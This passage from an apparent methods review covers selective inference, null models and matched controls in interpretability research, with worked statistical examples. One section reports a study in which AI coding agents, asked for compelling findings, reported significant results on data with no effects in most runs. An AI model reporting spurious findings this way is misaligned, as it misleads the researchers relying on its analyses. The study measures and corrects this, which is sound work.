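This calculation uses a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with everything below the threshold removed and the rest scaled up to a total probability of 1. When the researcher picks the token with the largest estimate, the distribution is truncated at the second-largest estimate instead of a fixed threshold, because the selected token's estimate only had to exceed that one.

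The truncation point is random, and its distribution depends on the unknown true effects of all the other tokens. *Inference conditional on selection* explains the usual solution, which is to also condition on the runner-up's observed value. The truncation point is then known, and the only remaining unknown is the winner's true effect. The interval remains valid because coverage that holds for every value of the runner-up also holds on average.

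In the earlier experiment, replacing "Wait" changed the success rate by 14 points with a standard error of 6.6. Suppose this was the largest of 20 independent estimates. The result then depends heavily on the runner-up:

| Analysis | One-sided p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.017 | 1 to 27 points |
| Conditional, runner-up at 4 points | 0.06 | −5 to 27 points |
| Conditional, runner-up at 12 points | 0.49 | −67 to 25 points |

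With the runner-up at 12 points, "Wait" ranks first by so little that its lead is hardly evidence of anything. The lower limit of −67 points shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on the extreme tail of a normal distribution, which approximates success rates poorly.

### A test for attention maps

Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, applied this idea to a much more complicated selection rule. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. Researchers often display the attention as a map over the image and interpret the areas with high values as the ones that mattered. The test has six steps:

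1. **Model the image.** Each pixel is a true intensity plus normally distributed noise. The true intensities can be anything, but the variances and correlations of the noise must be known or come from separate data.
2. **Select a region.** The attention region contains all pixels whose attention exceeds a threshold, which was 0.6 in the experiments. Each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so even an image of pure noise has an attention region.
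3. **State the null hypothesis.** The average true intensity is the same inside and outside the region. The test statistic z is the observed difference between the two averages, divided by its standard error.
4. **Reduce the problem to a line.** An image with 256 pixels can vary in 256 directions. The test holds everything about the image fixed except z, which leaves a single line of possible images. If the noise is independent across pixels, moving up this line brightens the whole region evenly and darkens the rest evenly.
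5. **Search the line.** At each point, the computer runs the transformer on the altered image and checks whether it would select exactly the same region. The values of z for which it would do so are the truncation region.
6. **Compute the p-value.** Under the null hypothesis, z has a standard normal distribution restricted to the truncation region. The selective p-value is the probability, within that region, of a value further from zero than the observed one.

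Suppose the observed z is 4, which has an ordinary two-sided p-value of 0.00006. If the transformer would select the same region for any z between 1 and 6, the selective p-value is 0.0002, and the finding remains significant. If it would select that region only for z between 3.8 and 6, the selective p-value is 0.44, because the transformer selects the region only when it is much brighter than the rest, and a z of 4 is unsurprising given that selection.

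The search in the fifth step is the hard part, because a transformer's attention is a complicated function of the image. Shiraishi and colleagues use a grid with a variable step size. If a pixel's attention is 0.1 above the threshold and can't change by more than 0.5 per unit of z, it can't cross the threshold within the next 0.2 units, so the search can skip ahead. They prove that the error in the p-value becomes negligible as the smallest step shrinks and the searched range grows. The proof requires a bound on how fast the attention can change, but in practice they estimate this bound with rules of thumb. They acknowledge that these rules may not work for every transformer.

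### Results on noise and on brain scans

The experiments measured the error rate on images of pure noise with 64 to 4,096 pixels, using models with up to 12.7 million parameters. Each setting used 1,000 images, and a further run brought this to 10,000. The selective test kept false positives to about the intended 5 percent throughout. The ordinary test did not, and neither did a permutation test that reran the model on images with shuffled pixels. When neighbouring pixels have correlated noise, shuffling destroys the correlation, so the shuffled images are not a fair comparison.

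The selective test was much more powerful than a Bonferroni correction in images with a bright patch, but the Bonferroni correction was a weak baseline because it counted every possible set of pixels as a candidate region. An image with 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ such sets, about 10⁷⁷, so the corrected threshold is nearly 19 standard errors.

The error rate remained correct when the noise variance was estimated from the same image. With non-normal noise, the error rate was usually only slightly too high, but the test seemed to fail for one skewed distribution, a normal distribution with an exponential component added.

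They also trained a model to recognise tumours in brain scans. For a scan with a tumour, both the ordinary and the selective p-values were 0.000. For a scan without one, the ordinary p-value was again 0.000, but the selective p-value was 0.801.

This example shows how large the correction can be, but a healthy scan is an imperfect test of false positives because the null hypothesis concerns average brightness, which varies in healthy tissue too. If an attention region covers bright tissue and the rest of the image includes dark background, the two averages really differ, and rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct even without a tumour. The simulations are better evidence about the error rate because the null hypothesis was true in them by construction.

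### The earlier test for salient regions

Some of the same researchers had already developed a test for convolutional networks, an older type of image model, in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023). The test works because many of these networks are piecewise linear. As z moves along the line, each pixel's score changes in straight segments, so a computer can solve for the exact points where it crosses the threshold without using a grid. Attention isn't piecewise linear because it involves exponentials and division.

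An easier method would be to condition on the straight segment as well as the region, considering only images that the network processes in the same linear way. This is valid but less likely to detect true regions. In the invented example with z = 4 and a region that stays the same from 1 to 6, suppose the current segment runs only from 3.8 to 4.2. Conditioning on the segment would raise the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.31. Miwa and colleagues instead join all the segments that lead to the same region, which found more true regions in simulations.

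They also test a different null hypothesis, comparing the salient region with the same region in a scan of a healthy person. This is closer to the medical question than comparing it with the rest of the image. In two scans without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 both times, while the selective p-values were 0.43 and 0.78. In a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0002.

Both methods require many runs of the network for a single p-value. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of runs by calculating the highest and lowest p-values that the unexplored parts of the line could produce. Once the highest possible value is below 0.05, the search can stop.

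Later work has extended these tests to other kinds of measurement. *Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2026) added time series such as electrical recordings of the brain. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) tested patches of microscope slides that a cancer classifier gave high attention. It compared each patch with a representative of the normal patches most similar to it, and conditioned on the choice of both. *si4onnx* (2025) is a software package for selective inference with deep learning models.

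### Significance is not reliance

A small p-value in the attention test means that the pixels inside the region differ in average intensity from those outside. The null hypothesis is about this difference, not the model's decision, although Shiraishi and colleagues present the test as a way to use attention as reliable evidence about that decision. The model affects the calculation only by determining the truncation region. Any other rule that selected the same region for the same values of z would give the same p-value, even if it had no connection to a diagnosis.

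The test can therefore mislead in both directions about what the model relies on. Suppose a scan has a bright label in one corner, and the model gives it high attention but would make the same diagnosis without it. The region is brighter, so a significant result would be correct but irrelevant to the diagnosis. A model could also recognise a tumour by its texture in a region of average brightness, and the test would find nothing. Shiraishi and colleagues mention that image filters could extend the test to properties other than brightness. This would help with texture, but the hypothesis would still be about the image rather than the model. To find out whether the model relies on a region, a researcher has to change the region and see whether the output changes.

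Hashimoto and colleagues are more careful on this point, noting that high attention can result from staining artifacts and need not reflect causal or clinically meaningful evidence. Their method tests only whether a patch differs from normal tissue. That may still be useful to a pathologist looking for abnormal tissue.

### Why text is harder

No published study appears to have applied this kind of test to tokens selected by a language model's attention or entropy. One obstacle is that words are discrete. The test searches along a continuous line of inputs, which is possible with images because their brightness can change gradually, but there is no such line between a sentence with "Wait" and one with "So".

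A more basic problem is that text has no natural noise. A second scan of the same brain would give slightly different pixel values, and a researcher can estimate how different, but the question "What is 17 × 24?" is the same every time. She could add normal noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, but the noisy embeddings wouldn't correspond to any words, and she would have to make up the size of the noise. Doubling its standard deviation would turn a z of 4 into a z of 2 and raise the ordinary p-value from 0.00006 to 0.046.

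Language-model studies use other methods. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) chose attention heads on separate blocks of conversation from those used to evaluate them, a form of sample splitting. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tested whether a selected token's attention to the words of a prefix was unusually high. It randomly rearranged the token's attention values over the eligible earlier positions and counted how often the prefix received at least as much attention as before. It did this only for the token it had already selected, so the p-values would be too small if the selection favoured tokens with high attention to the prefix. The study used the p-values mainly to rank parts of the model, which is less demanding than claiming that a particular token is significant.

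The obstacles apply to scores calculated from a fixed text. Replacement effects do have natural noise from the sampled continuations, and conditional inference works for them without any embeddings. Take the rule that keeps a token if its estimated effect is at least 50 percentage points with four continuations per arm. Consider only positive effects, and suppose the model succeeds half the time with either word:

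| Estimated effect | Ordinary one-sided p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 37/256 = 0.14 | 37/37 = 1.00 |
| 75 points | 9/256 = 0.035 | 9/37 = 0.24 |
| 100 points | 1/256 = 0.004 | 1/37 = 0.027 |

Even the largest possible effect is only modest evidence once the researcher accounts for the selection. In a real study, she wouldn't know the success rate and would have to allow for that uncertainty too.

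### Replaying the selection

The closest application involving language models is to AI agents that analyse data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four such agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but only within families of tests that they had chosen using the data.

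Nobody can write down an agent's selection rule, but it is possible to run the agent again. Gunsilius and colleagues replay it on subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. By Bayes' rule, the selective p-value equals the ordinary one multiplied by

λ = P(selected | a result at least this favourable) / P(selected).

The threshold example is a special case. A token with a score of at least 3.0 always passes, so λ = 1/0.00621 = 161, and 161 × 0.00135 gives 0.22 again. If an agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. In simulations, the method brought the rate of false findings close to 5 percent.

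A researcher who noticed "Wait" while reading responses can't replay her own reading, but she could have an agent search the responses and then replay the agent. This would take many replays if the agent rarely chose the same token again. With a selection rate of 1 in 200, a thousand replays would produce only about five selections, too few for a precise estimate of λ. The method also assumes that the agent's behaviour stabilises as the dataset grows and that its instructions don't depend on the data. A researcher who keeps rewriting the prompt until she likes the result adds a selection step that the replays don't include.

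### What conditioning costs

Other conditional methods need an explicit selection rule. *Inference conditional on selection* warns that unrecorded exploration is unlikely to provide one, and that researchers usually have to redo the mathematics for each new rule. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* aims to automate this work for one class of algorithms.

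The requirement can also limit how researchers analyse their data. The review tried several methods on single-cell gene activity data, where the task was to cluster the cells and then test which genes differ between the clusters. The conditional method worked only with particular clustering algorithms and could not use the preprocessing that the other methods used. Its results also depended on the clustering's random seed. On cells of a single type, its p-values looked reasonably accurate even though the data were clearly not normal, but small changes in how this test set was built made them much less accurate. Researchers who cluster the activations of a language model could run into the same problems.

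The other major cost is the width of the intervals. For a token that passes a threshold of 2.5, the 95 percent intervals in standard errors are:

| Observed score | Selective one-sided p-value | Conditional interval | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.75 | −34.3 to 3.6 | 0.6 to 4.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.22 | −4.5 to 4.8 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| 3.5 | 0.037 | −0.4 to 5.4 | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.0005 | 2.1 to 6.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
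| 5.5 | 0.000003 | 3.5 to 7.5 | 3.5 to 7.5 |

The lower limit falls so far because a token with a strongly negative effect would almost never pass the threshold, and when it did, it would barely pass, with a score like 2.6. The data therefore can't rule out very negative effects, even if they are implausible for other reasons. As the score approaches the threshold, the lower limit goes to minus infinity.

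Adding a little random noise before the selection makes this problem much smaller. Suppose the researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, keeps the tokens whose noisy scores exceed 2.5, and then analyses the original scores. A token whose original score is slightly below 2.5 can now pass, so the threshold no longer cuts the distribution off sharply. For an original score of 3.0, the selective p-value falls from 0.22 to 0.10, and the lower limit of the interval rises from −4.5 to −1.2. But the selection is less accurate and depends partly on chance. A token with an original score of 3.0 would be kept only 84 percent of the time.

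### Conditioning or splitting

Splitting the data in half makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide, however strong the effect is. The width of a conditional interval depends on how far the token's score is above the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, the conditional interval is narrower than the interval from half the data if the score is above about 3.6, and wider otherwise. The review found a similar pattern with decision trees that divided simulated data into groups. Conditional inference identified the groups more accurately than splitting because it used all the data for the search. Its intervals were very wide when the differences between groups were small, but typically narrower than those from splitting when the differences were large.

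Conditional inference is most useful when there is only one copy of the data and the selection rule is explicit. A brain scan, for example, can't be divided into two independent scans. Data thinning could produce two noisier versions of it, but the model would then select a region in a noisier scan than the one the doctor wants to understand. Conditional inference also suits a published table of estimated effects, if the table gives the standard errors and the authors stated their rule for choosing which effects to highlight.

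Splitting is better than conditional inference when the search was informal or the noise distribution is unknown. Sampling new continuations is also usually better for replacement effects in language models. If "Wait" beat the runner-up by only 2 points, another 100 continuations per arm would give a new estimate with an interval of about ±13 points, while the conditional interval from the original data runs from −67 to 25.

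## Null models and matched controls

Corrections for many tests, data splitting and conditional inference make a p-value accurate for its null hypothesis, but they don't ensure that rejecting that hypothesis is informative. Suppose a sparse-autoencoder feature is more active in chains of reasoning than in ordinary web text, and the difference remains significant after every correction described so far. The researcher can then reject the hypothesis that the feature is equally active in both kinds of text. But that hypothesis is also false for a feature that only detects the word "Wait", so rejecting it is weak evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

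### Three null hypotheses for one result

Suppose a probe uses a model's activations to predict whether a film review is positive, and it is right for 75 percent of 1,000 new reviews, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The table compares this accuracy with three invented baselines, which we treat as exact.

| Null hypothesis | Comparison | Baseline accuracy | Lead of the probe, in standard errors |
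|---|---|---|---|
| The activations have no association with sentiment | The same probe with shuffled labels | 50% | 18 |
| A randomly initialised network would do as well | The same probe on an untrained copy of the model | 70% | 3.7 |
| A simpler property would do as well | A classifier that sees only word counts | 74% | 0.7 |

Rejecting the first hypothesis supports the claim that a probe can decode sentiment from the activations, and rejecting the second supports the claim that training made this easier. The third hypothesis was not rejected, so the result provides no evidence that the model does more than register which words occur. The untrained copy is a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. The equivalent for a set of selected tokens is a matched control, a comparison set that resembles the selected tokens in everything except the property claimed to matter.

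He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used all three kinds of comparison in *Learning to Read Out*. They trained probes to decode whether the subject of a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" is singular or plural. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the probe was nearly perfect after 512 steps of the model's training, when the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. Probes that saw only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, as did probes on random numbers. No noun appeared in both the training and test prompts, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural. Probes trained on shuffled labels were less than 56 percent accurate, and a probe on the untrained model showed what was decodable before any learning.

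### A random network that seems to read film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead fish, applies standard methods to an untrained version of the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its activations over the tokens of each sentence. For each layer, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated each with the sentiment of the sentences. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05.

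With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.113 is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. A researcher who tested 20 components in each of 12 layers would expect 12 such results by chance. The study deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and its authors don't expect these correlations to survive a correction.

A simple probe trained on activations from the same random network also had cross-validated accuracy above chance. This result is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network still gives each word its own starting vector, so the average over a sentence contains information about which words are in it. A probe can learn that sentences with "terrible" are usually negative, even though the network has no representation of sentiment.

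The proposed remedy is a test against random networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained model and record a statistic T, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Give the model new random weights and repeat the whole analysis. Do this B times.
3. Compute a p-value from the number of random networks that reach T, as in Burns and colleagues' test with randomly drawn words.

The false-positive rate is correct for any number of random networks B, but the smallest possible p-value is again 1/(B + 1). If a researcher tests 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0042, so no layer can be significant with fewer than 239 random networks.

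The study used 100 random networks in each of three experiments. The first concerned sentiment, this time with 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The gap grew in later layers, and the test could have missed a small advantage, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

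In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks, and the effects were much smaller than those measured against guessing. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes straight from the word vectors and would pass through random layers too.

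The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M, a small language model, represents where places are, using probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The random networks kept the trained word vectors, which already accounted for about 45 percent of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. This figure is high because the random networks differ so little from one another, so it is evidence that the improvement is real but doesn't show that it is large.

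A researcher can choose from several null models, and each supports a different conclusion:

| Null model | What it preserves | What a difference from it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Training mattered |
| Random layers with trained word vectors | Also what the model learned about single words | The trained layers added something |
| One block random | The rest of the trained model | That block contributes |
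| A partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned by that point | The finding depends on later training |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances between activations | Individual units are special |
| Shuffled labels | The model and its activations | The activations are related to the labels |

Rotated activations are a poor null model for most linear probes, because applying the same rotation to a probe's weights gives the same accuracy. They are useful for testing claims about single neurons, because the rotation mixes neurons together.

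### Interpretability scores on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with ones trained on versions of the same models with random weights. A second language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the feature. At the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, features from the trained and random models had similar scores.

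The scores fell to nearly chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that the network could no longer recognise repeated words. This suggests that recognising words is enough for a high score. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and a description like "active on the word 'Wait'" predicts such a feature's activity very well. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the score didn't capture this difference.

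The similarity is therefore a fault of the score and doesn't imply that the trained features are meaningless. In smaller models, the random networks did score lower. Other measures can also separate the two kinds of feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scored features by whether a description could explain their effect on the model's output. Features from trained autoencoders did better in later layers, but random features had uninterpretable effects even there.

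In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They set either the features' directions or the patterns that activate the features to random values, held these fixed, and trained the rest. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. One of the three baselines was not fully random, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees during training.

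They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the known features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are wrong.

### Four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes the failures of estimation error, mismatch, misspecification and non-identifiability. The examples in the table are invented.

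| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The list of important tokens changes with new continuations | More data and corrections for many tests |
| Misspecification | A list of single tokens can't describe an effect that needs two words together | A richer class of explanations |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits reproduce the model's answers equally well | Different experiments, or a narrower class of explanations |
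| Mismatch | The researcher measures entropy but claims causal importance | Measuring the claimed quantity, and null models |

The random BERT's results mix estimation error with mismatch. The correlations were uncorrected. A probe's accuracy measures how well the probe can decode information, which doesn't establish what the network computes.

The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny system. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both units all pass.

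More data can't help the researcher choose between circuits A and B, because she has already seen both possible inputs. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help either, because A and B are the same size. Bootstrapping won't reveal the ambiguity if her software always tries A first, because it will return the same circuit every time, with a Jaccard index of 1.

A different experiment, setting A to 1 while X is 0, does help. The output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the results of all such interventions. She knew which interventions to try here, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

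Claims about a token's importance can have the same structure. Suppose a model always writes "Let me check" when it is prevented from writing "Wait". Replacing "Wait" then has no effect on the answer, even though the model needs one of the two phrases to reach that answer.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced it perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Widening the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median count from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so large language models may be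 more constrained than these small networks, but they are too large for a full count.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses five positions that differ from its own. Some researchers expect better methods to fix the faults one by one. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are already statistical remedies. Others prefer simple explanations, which rules out some candidates but doesn't always leave only one, as the tie between A and B shows. A third group believes that a network really implements one particular algorithm. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that the evidence would still have to identify which one.

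Bordt and colleagues' view of explanations as descriptive statistics is compatible with the paper if the claim is descriptive. A claim that a component carries out a step of a computation is about interventions and needs causal evidence.

The fifth position is that explanations only have to be useful. The paper largely agrees, but adds that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be harmless if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. But usefulness can depend on which explanation is right. An engineer who believes that the circuit with only A produces a harmful output would remove A, but B would keep producing it.

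The paper exempts studies of what people understand, systems without a fixed distribution of inputs, and exploratory work that generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

### Features that seem to represent reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined a common way of finding features for reasoning, which is to run a model on reasoning text and on ordinary text and keep the features whose activity differs most. They applied it in 22 configurations covering several models, layers and datasets. They drew 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from each kind of text and recorded each feature's highest activity in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. The candidates also had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected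 test at the 0.01 level, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the differences.

They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45 to 90 percent of the candidate features in the 14 main configurations, and 43 percent in two further configurations with Gemma-2 models.

Each figure counts a feature if the most effective of eight insertion methods produced a d of at least 0.2. Choosing the best of eight biases the results slightly towards large effects. With 500 passages per condition, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so at most about 0.6 percent of unaffected features would pass by chance. A more serious concern is that a d of 0.2 is a small effect. Only 23 to 66 percent of candidates in the main configurations had a large effect (a d of at least 0.8).

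The size of the effect also depends on whether one uses means or medians. In one configuration with Gemma-3-12B, the mean activity over features was 417 in ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 in reasoning text, so the insertions closed 94 percent of the gap. But a few very active features dominate these means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertions closed only 36 percent. Ma and colleagues compared the altered text with unaltered text. Inserting equally common tokens that don't activate the feature would have been a better control, because any stray words make a text unusual.

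For features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked for counterexamples. It guessed what each feature detects, wrote non-reasoning text with that pattern, and paraphrased reasoning text to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. None of the 248 features in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One, for example, responded to first-person planning. It was active on a text about assembling a bookshelf but not on a paraphrased solution to a division problem.

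This evidence has two weaknesses. Some counterexamples depend on a narrow definition of reasoning, since working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom arguably counts as reasoning. The search may also be so thorough that any feature would fail it. Running it on features with a well-established meaning, such as detectors of a programming language, would show how often a feature with a good label passes.

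In a small steering experiment, they amplified three features of Gemma-3-12B while it answered questions. They describe the outcome as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the declines were large:

| Test | No amplification | Feature 1053 amplified | Feature 0 amplified | Feature 578 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

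GPQA is a science test with four options per question, so guessing would give 25 percent. The model scored 13.6 and 20.2 percent, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The intervention added twice a feature's highest observed activity, which may have disrupted the model. Adding a random direction of the same length would have tested this. Without that control, the experiment is little evidence for or against a role in reasoning, and Ma and colleagues don't consider steering a reliable test of such a role.

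### Why new data would confirm the wrong label

The candidates were mislabelled because of confounding, which new data doesn't remove. Suppose a feature is active exactly when a passage contains "Wait", which occurs in 40 percent of reasoning passages and 2 percent of ordinary ones. A researcher who selects the feature on half of the data and tests it on the other half, with 500 passages of each kind, should again find a difference of about 38 percentage points, nearly 17 standard errors from zero. This test correctly confirms that the feature is active more often in reasoning passages, but calling it a "reasoning" feature is still wrong because it detects the word "Wait".

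Comparing only passages that contain "Wait" would reveal the error. The feature is active in all of them, with or without reasoning, so the difference is zero.

Repeating the selection on a different source of reasoning text can also reveal a problem. Ma and colleagues selected one list of 100 features using difficult mathematics problems and a second using general questions. The lists shared only 11 to 32 features, which is surprisingly few if they represent reasoning in general. But a feature for the word "Wait" could still appear on both lists, since many kinds of reasoning text contain it.

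Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Many autoencoders are trained with a penalty on each active feature, proportional to its activity. This in effect subtracts a fixed amount from each feature and removes any feature smaller than that amount. If the amount is 0.1, a cue of size 1 along one direction shrinks to 0.9. If the rest of the reasoning signal has the same total size but is spread over 400 directions, each part is typically about 0.05, and most parts disappear. By the paper's formula, at most 5.4 percent of the squared size of that signal survives. This model is idealised and doesn't describe how training proceeds, but it makes the bias towards single words plausible.

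### Building a matched control for tokens

The random-token comparisons for forking tokens held the number of tokens constant but not their frequency or position. A matched control also has to hold constant the simpler properties that might explain a result, and these depend on which importance score is used. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift when a model receives privileged information. Large shifts in both directions occurred mostly on easily replaced words such as "But", "So" and "Wait". By contrast, the highest scores in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) went disproportionately to content words.

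Tokens selected by entropy are worth matching with controls on four properties: frequency (how common the token is in the model's responses), position (how far through the response it comes), sentence boundary (whether it opens a sentence), and surprise (−log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote). Sentence boundaries matter because many words can follow a full stop, so even a simple table of which word follows which would give high entropy there.

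A researcher could build the control in five steps:

1. Divide frequency and surprise into bands and each response into tenths.
2. For each selected token, draw an unselected one from the same response, with the same bands, the same tenth and the same sentence-boundary status. Using the same response also holds the difficulty of the question constant.
3. Check that the two sets really are alike on all four properties, and count the selected tokens that have no match.
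4. Measure the replacement effect in both sets with new continuations.
5. Average the differences within pairs, and bootstrap whole prompts to get the standard error.

Suppose that replacing a token changes the success rate by 10 points if the token opens a sentence and by 2 points otherwise, regardless of its entropy. Suppose also that 60 percent of the selected tokens open a sentence, compared with 5 percent of the others. The average effect is then 6.8 points for the selected tokens and 2.4 points for the others. The selected tokens seem to matter nearly three times as much, but the difference disappears when the researcher matches tokens on whether they open a sentence.

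A finding can also hold up against matched controls. He and colleagues tested whether a model's output vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary, reflect categories of meaning such as names of animals. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy of their probes over 35 categories rose from 50 percent before the model's training to 87 percent at the end. They repeated the analysis with random sets of tokens matched on frequency, length, vector length, spacing and type of token. They also shuffled the category labels among tokens similar in these properties. After 1,000 training steps, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both controls. When they kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the train-test split, the final accuracy fell only to 84 percent.

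Researchers can control for position within a single sentence. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced a model's activations with random ones at four places in a sentence, at two stages of training. All four replacements affected the output, so an effect at one place would not have set it apart. But the effect changed sign between the two stages only at the second mention of the subject.

### Matching on too much

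A control can also be too similar to the selected set. Suppose "Wait" helps because it often leads the model to check its work. The model checks in 50 percent of continuations after "Wait" and 10 percent after "So". It succeeds in 80 percent of continuations with a check and 60 percent of those without. The success rates are then 70 percent after "Wait" and 62 percent after "So", a true effect of 8 points. If the researcher compares only continuations that contain a check, or only those that don't, she finds no effect, because she has held constant the checking through which "Wait" helps. Matching only on properties fixed before the token was written avoids this mistake.

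Matching on a property that is part of the claim can also be a mistake. High-entropy tokens tend to have high surprise, so if the claim is that tokens matter because the model is uncertain there, matching on surprise removes much of the effect being tested. It also produces unusual controls. An unselected token with a surprise of 4 bits had a probability of only 6 percent, usually at a place where the model gave another word a much higher probability, so it may well be an error. Matching on surprise makes more sense for the claim that turning points in an argument matter more than other uncertain tokens.

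The strictest control matches on the word itself. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compared identical tokens, mostly function words and common connectives, across different kinds of reasoning steps. This suits a claim about context, because the word can't explain any difference. It can't test the claim that "Wait" matters more than other words, because that requires comparing different words.

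Strict matching also leaves more tokens without a partner. If nearly every "Wait" passes the entropy threshold, almost no unselected ones remain, and the result describes only the few selected tokens with a match. It therefore helps to report the comparison with a loose control and again after adding each matching property. If the difference is 8 points after matching on frequency and position but 1 point after adding sentence boundaries, most of the apparent importance comes from being at the start of a sentence.

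## Analytic flexibility and the lessons of the replication crisis

A researcher who builds a matched control has to decide how wide to make the frequency bands, which properties to match on, and what to do with tokens that have no match. Each decision has several defensible answers, which can lead to different results. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. These choices became a major concern during the replication crisis, when researchers in psychology and brain imaging found that many published results did not hold up.

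### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, as a sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented a scan of a dead Atlantic salmon. During the scan, described in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they showed the fish 48 photographs of people and asked it what emotion each person felt. They compared every voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. With a threshold of p < 0.001 and no correction for the number of tests, they found a cluster of active voxels in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. Neither cluster was significant after correction, even when they allowed a false discovery rate or a family-wise error rate of 25 percent.

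At that threshold, a full scan of 130,000 voxels would produce 130 false positives on average. Bennett and colleagues also checked how often researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In five journals in 2008, 347 of 490 fMRI studies (71 percent) did so, but only 9 of 42 presenters did at one conference poster session. Many of the others relied on rules of thumb, such as p < 0.005 in at least ten neighbouring voxels. Some researchers misread earlier simulations as showing that this rule gave a false positive in fewer than one in a million analyses, but it gives one in almost every analysis of random noise.

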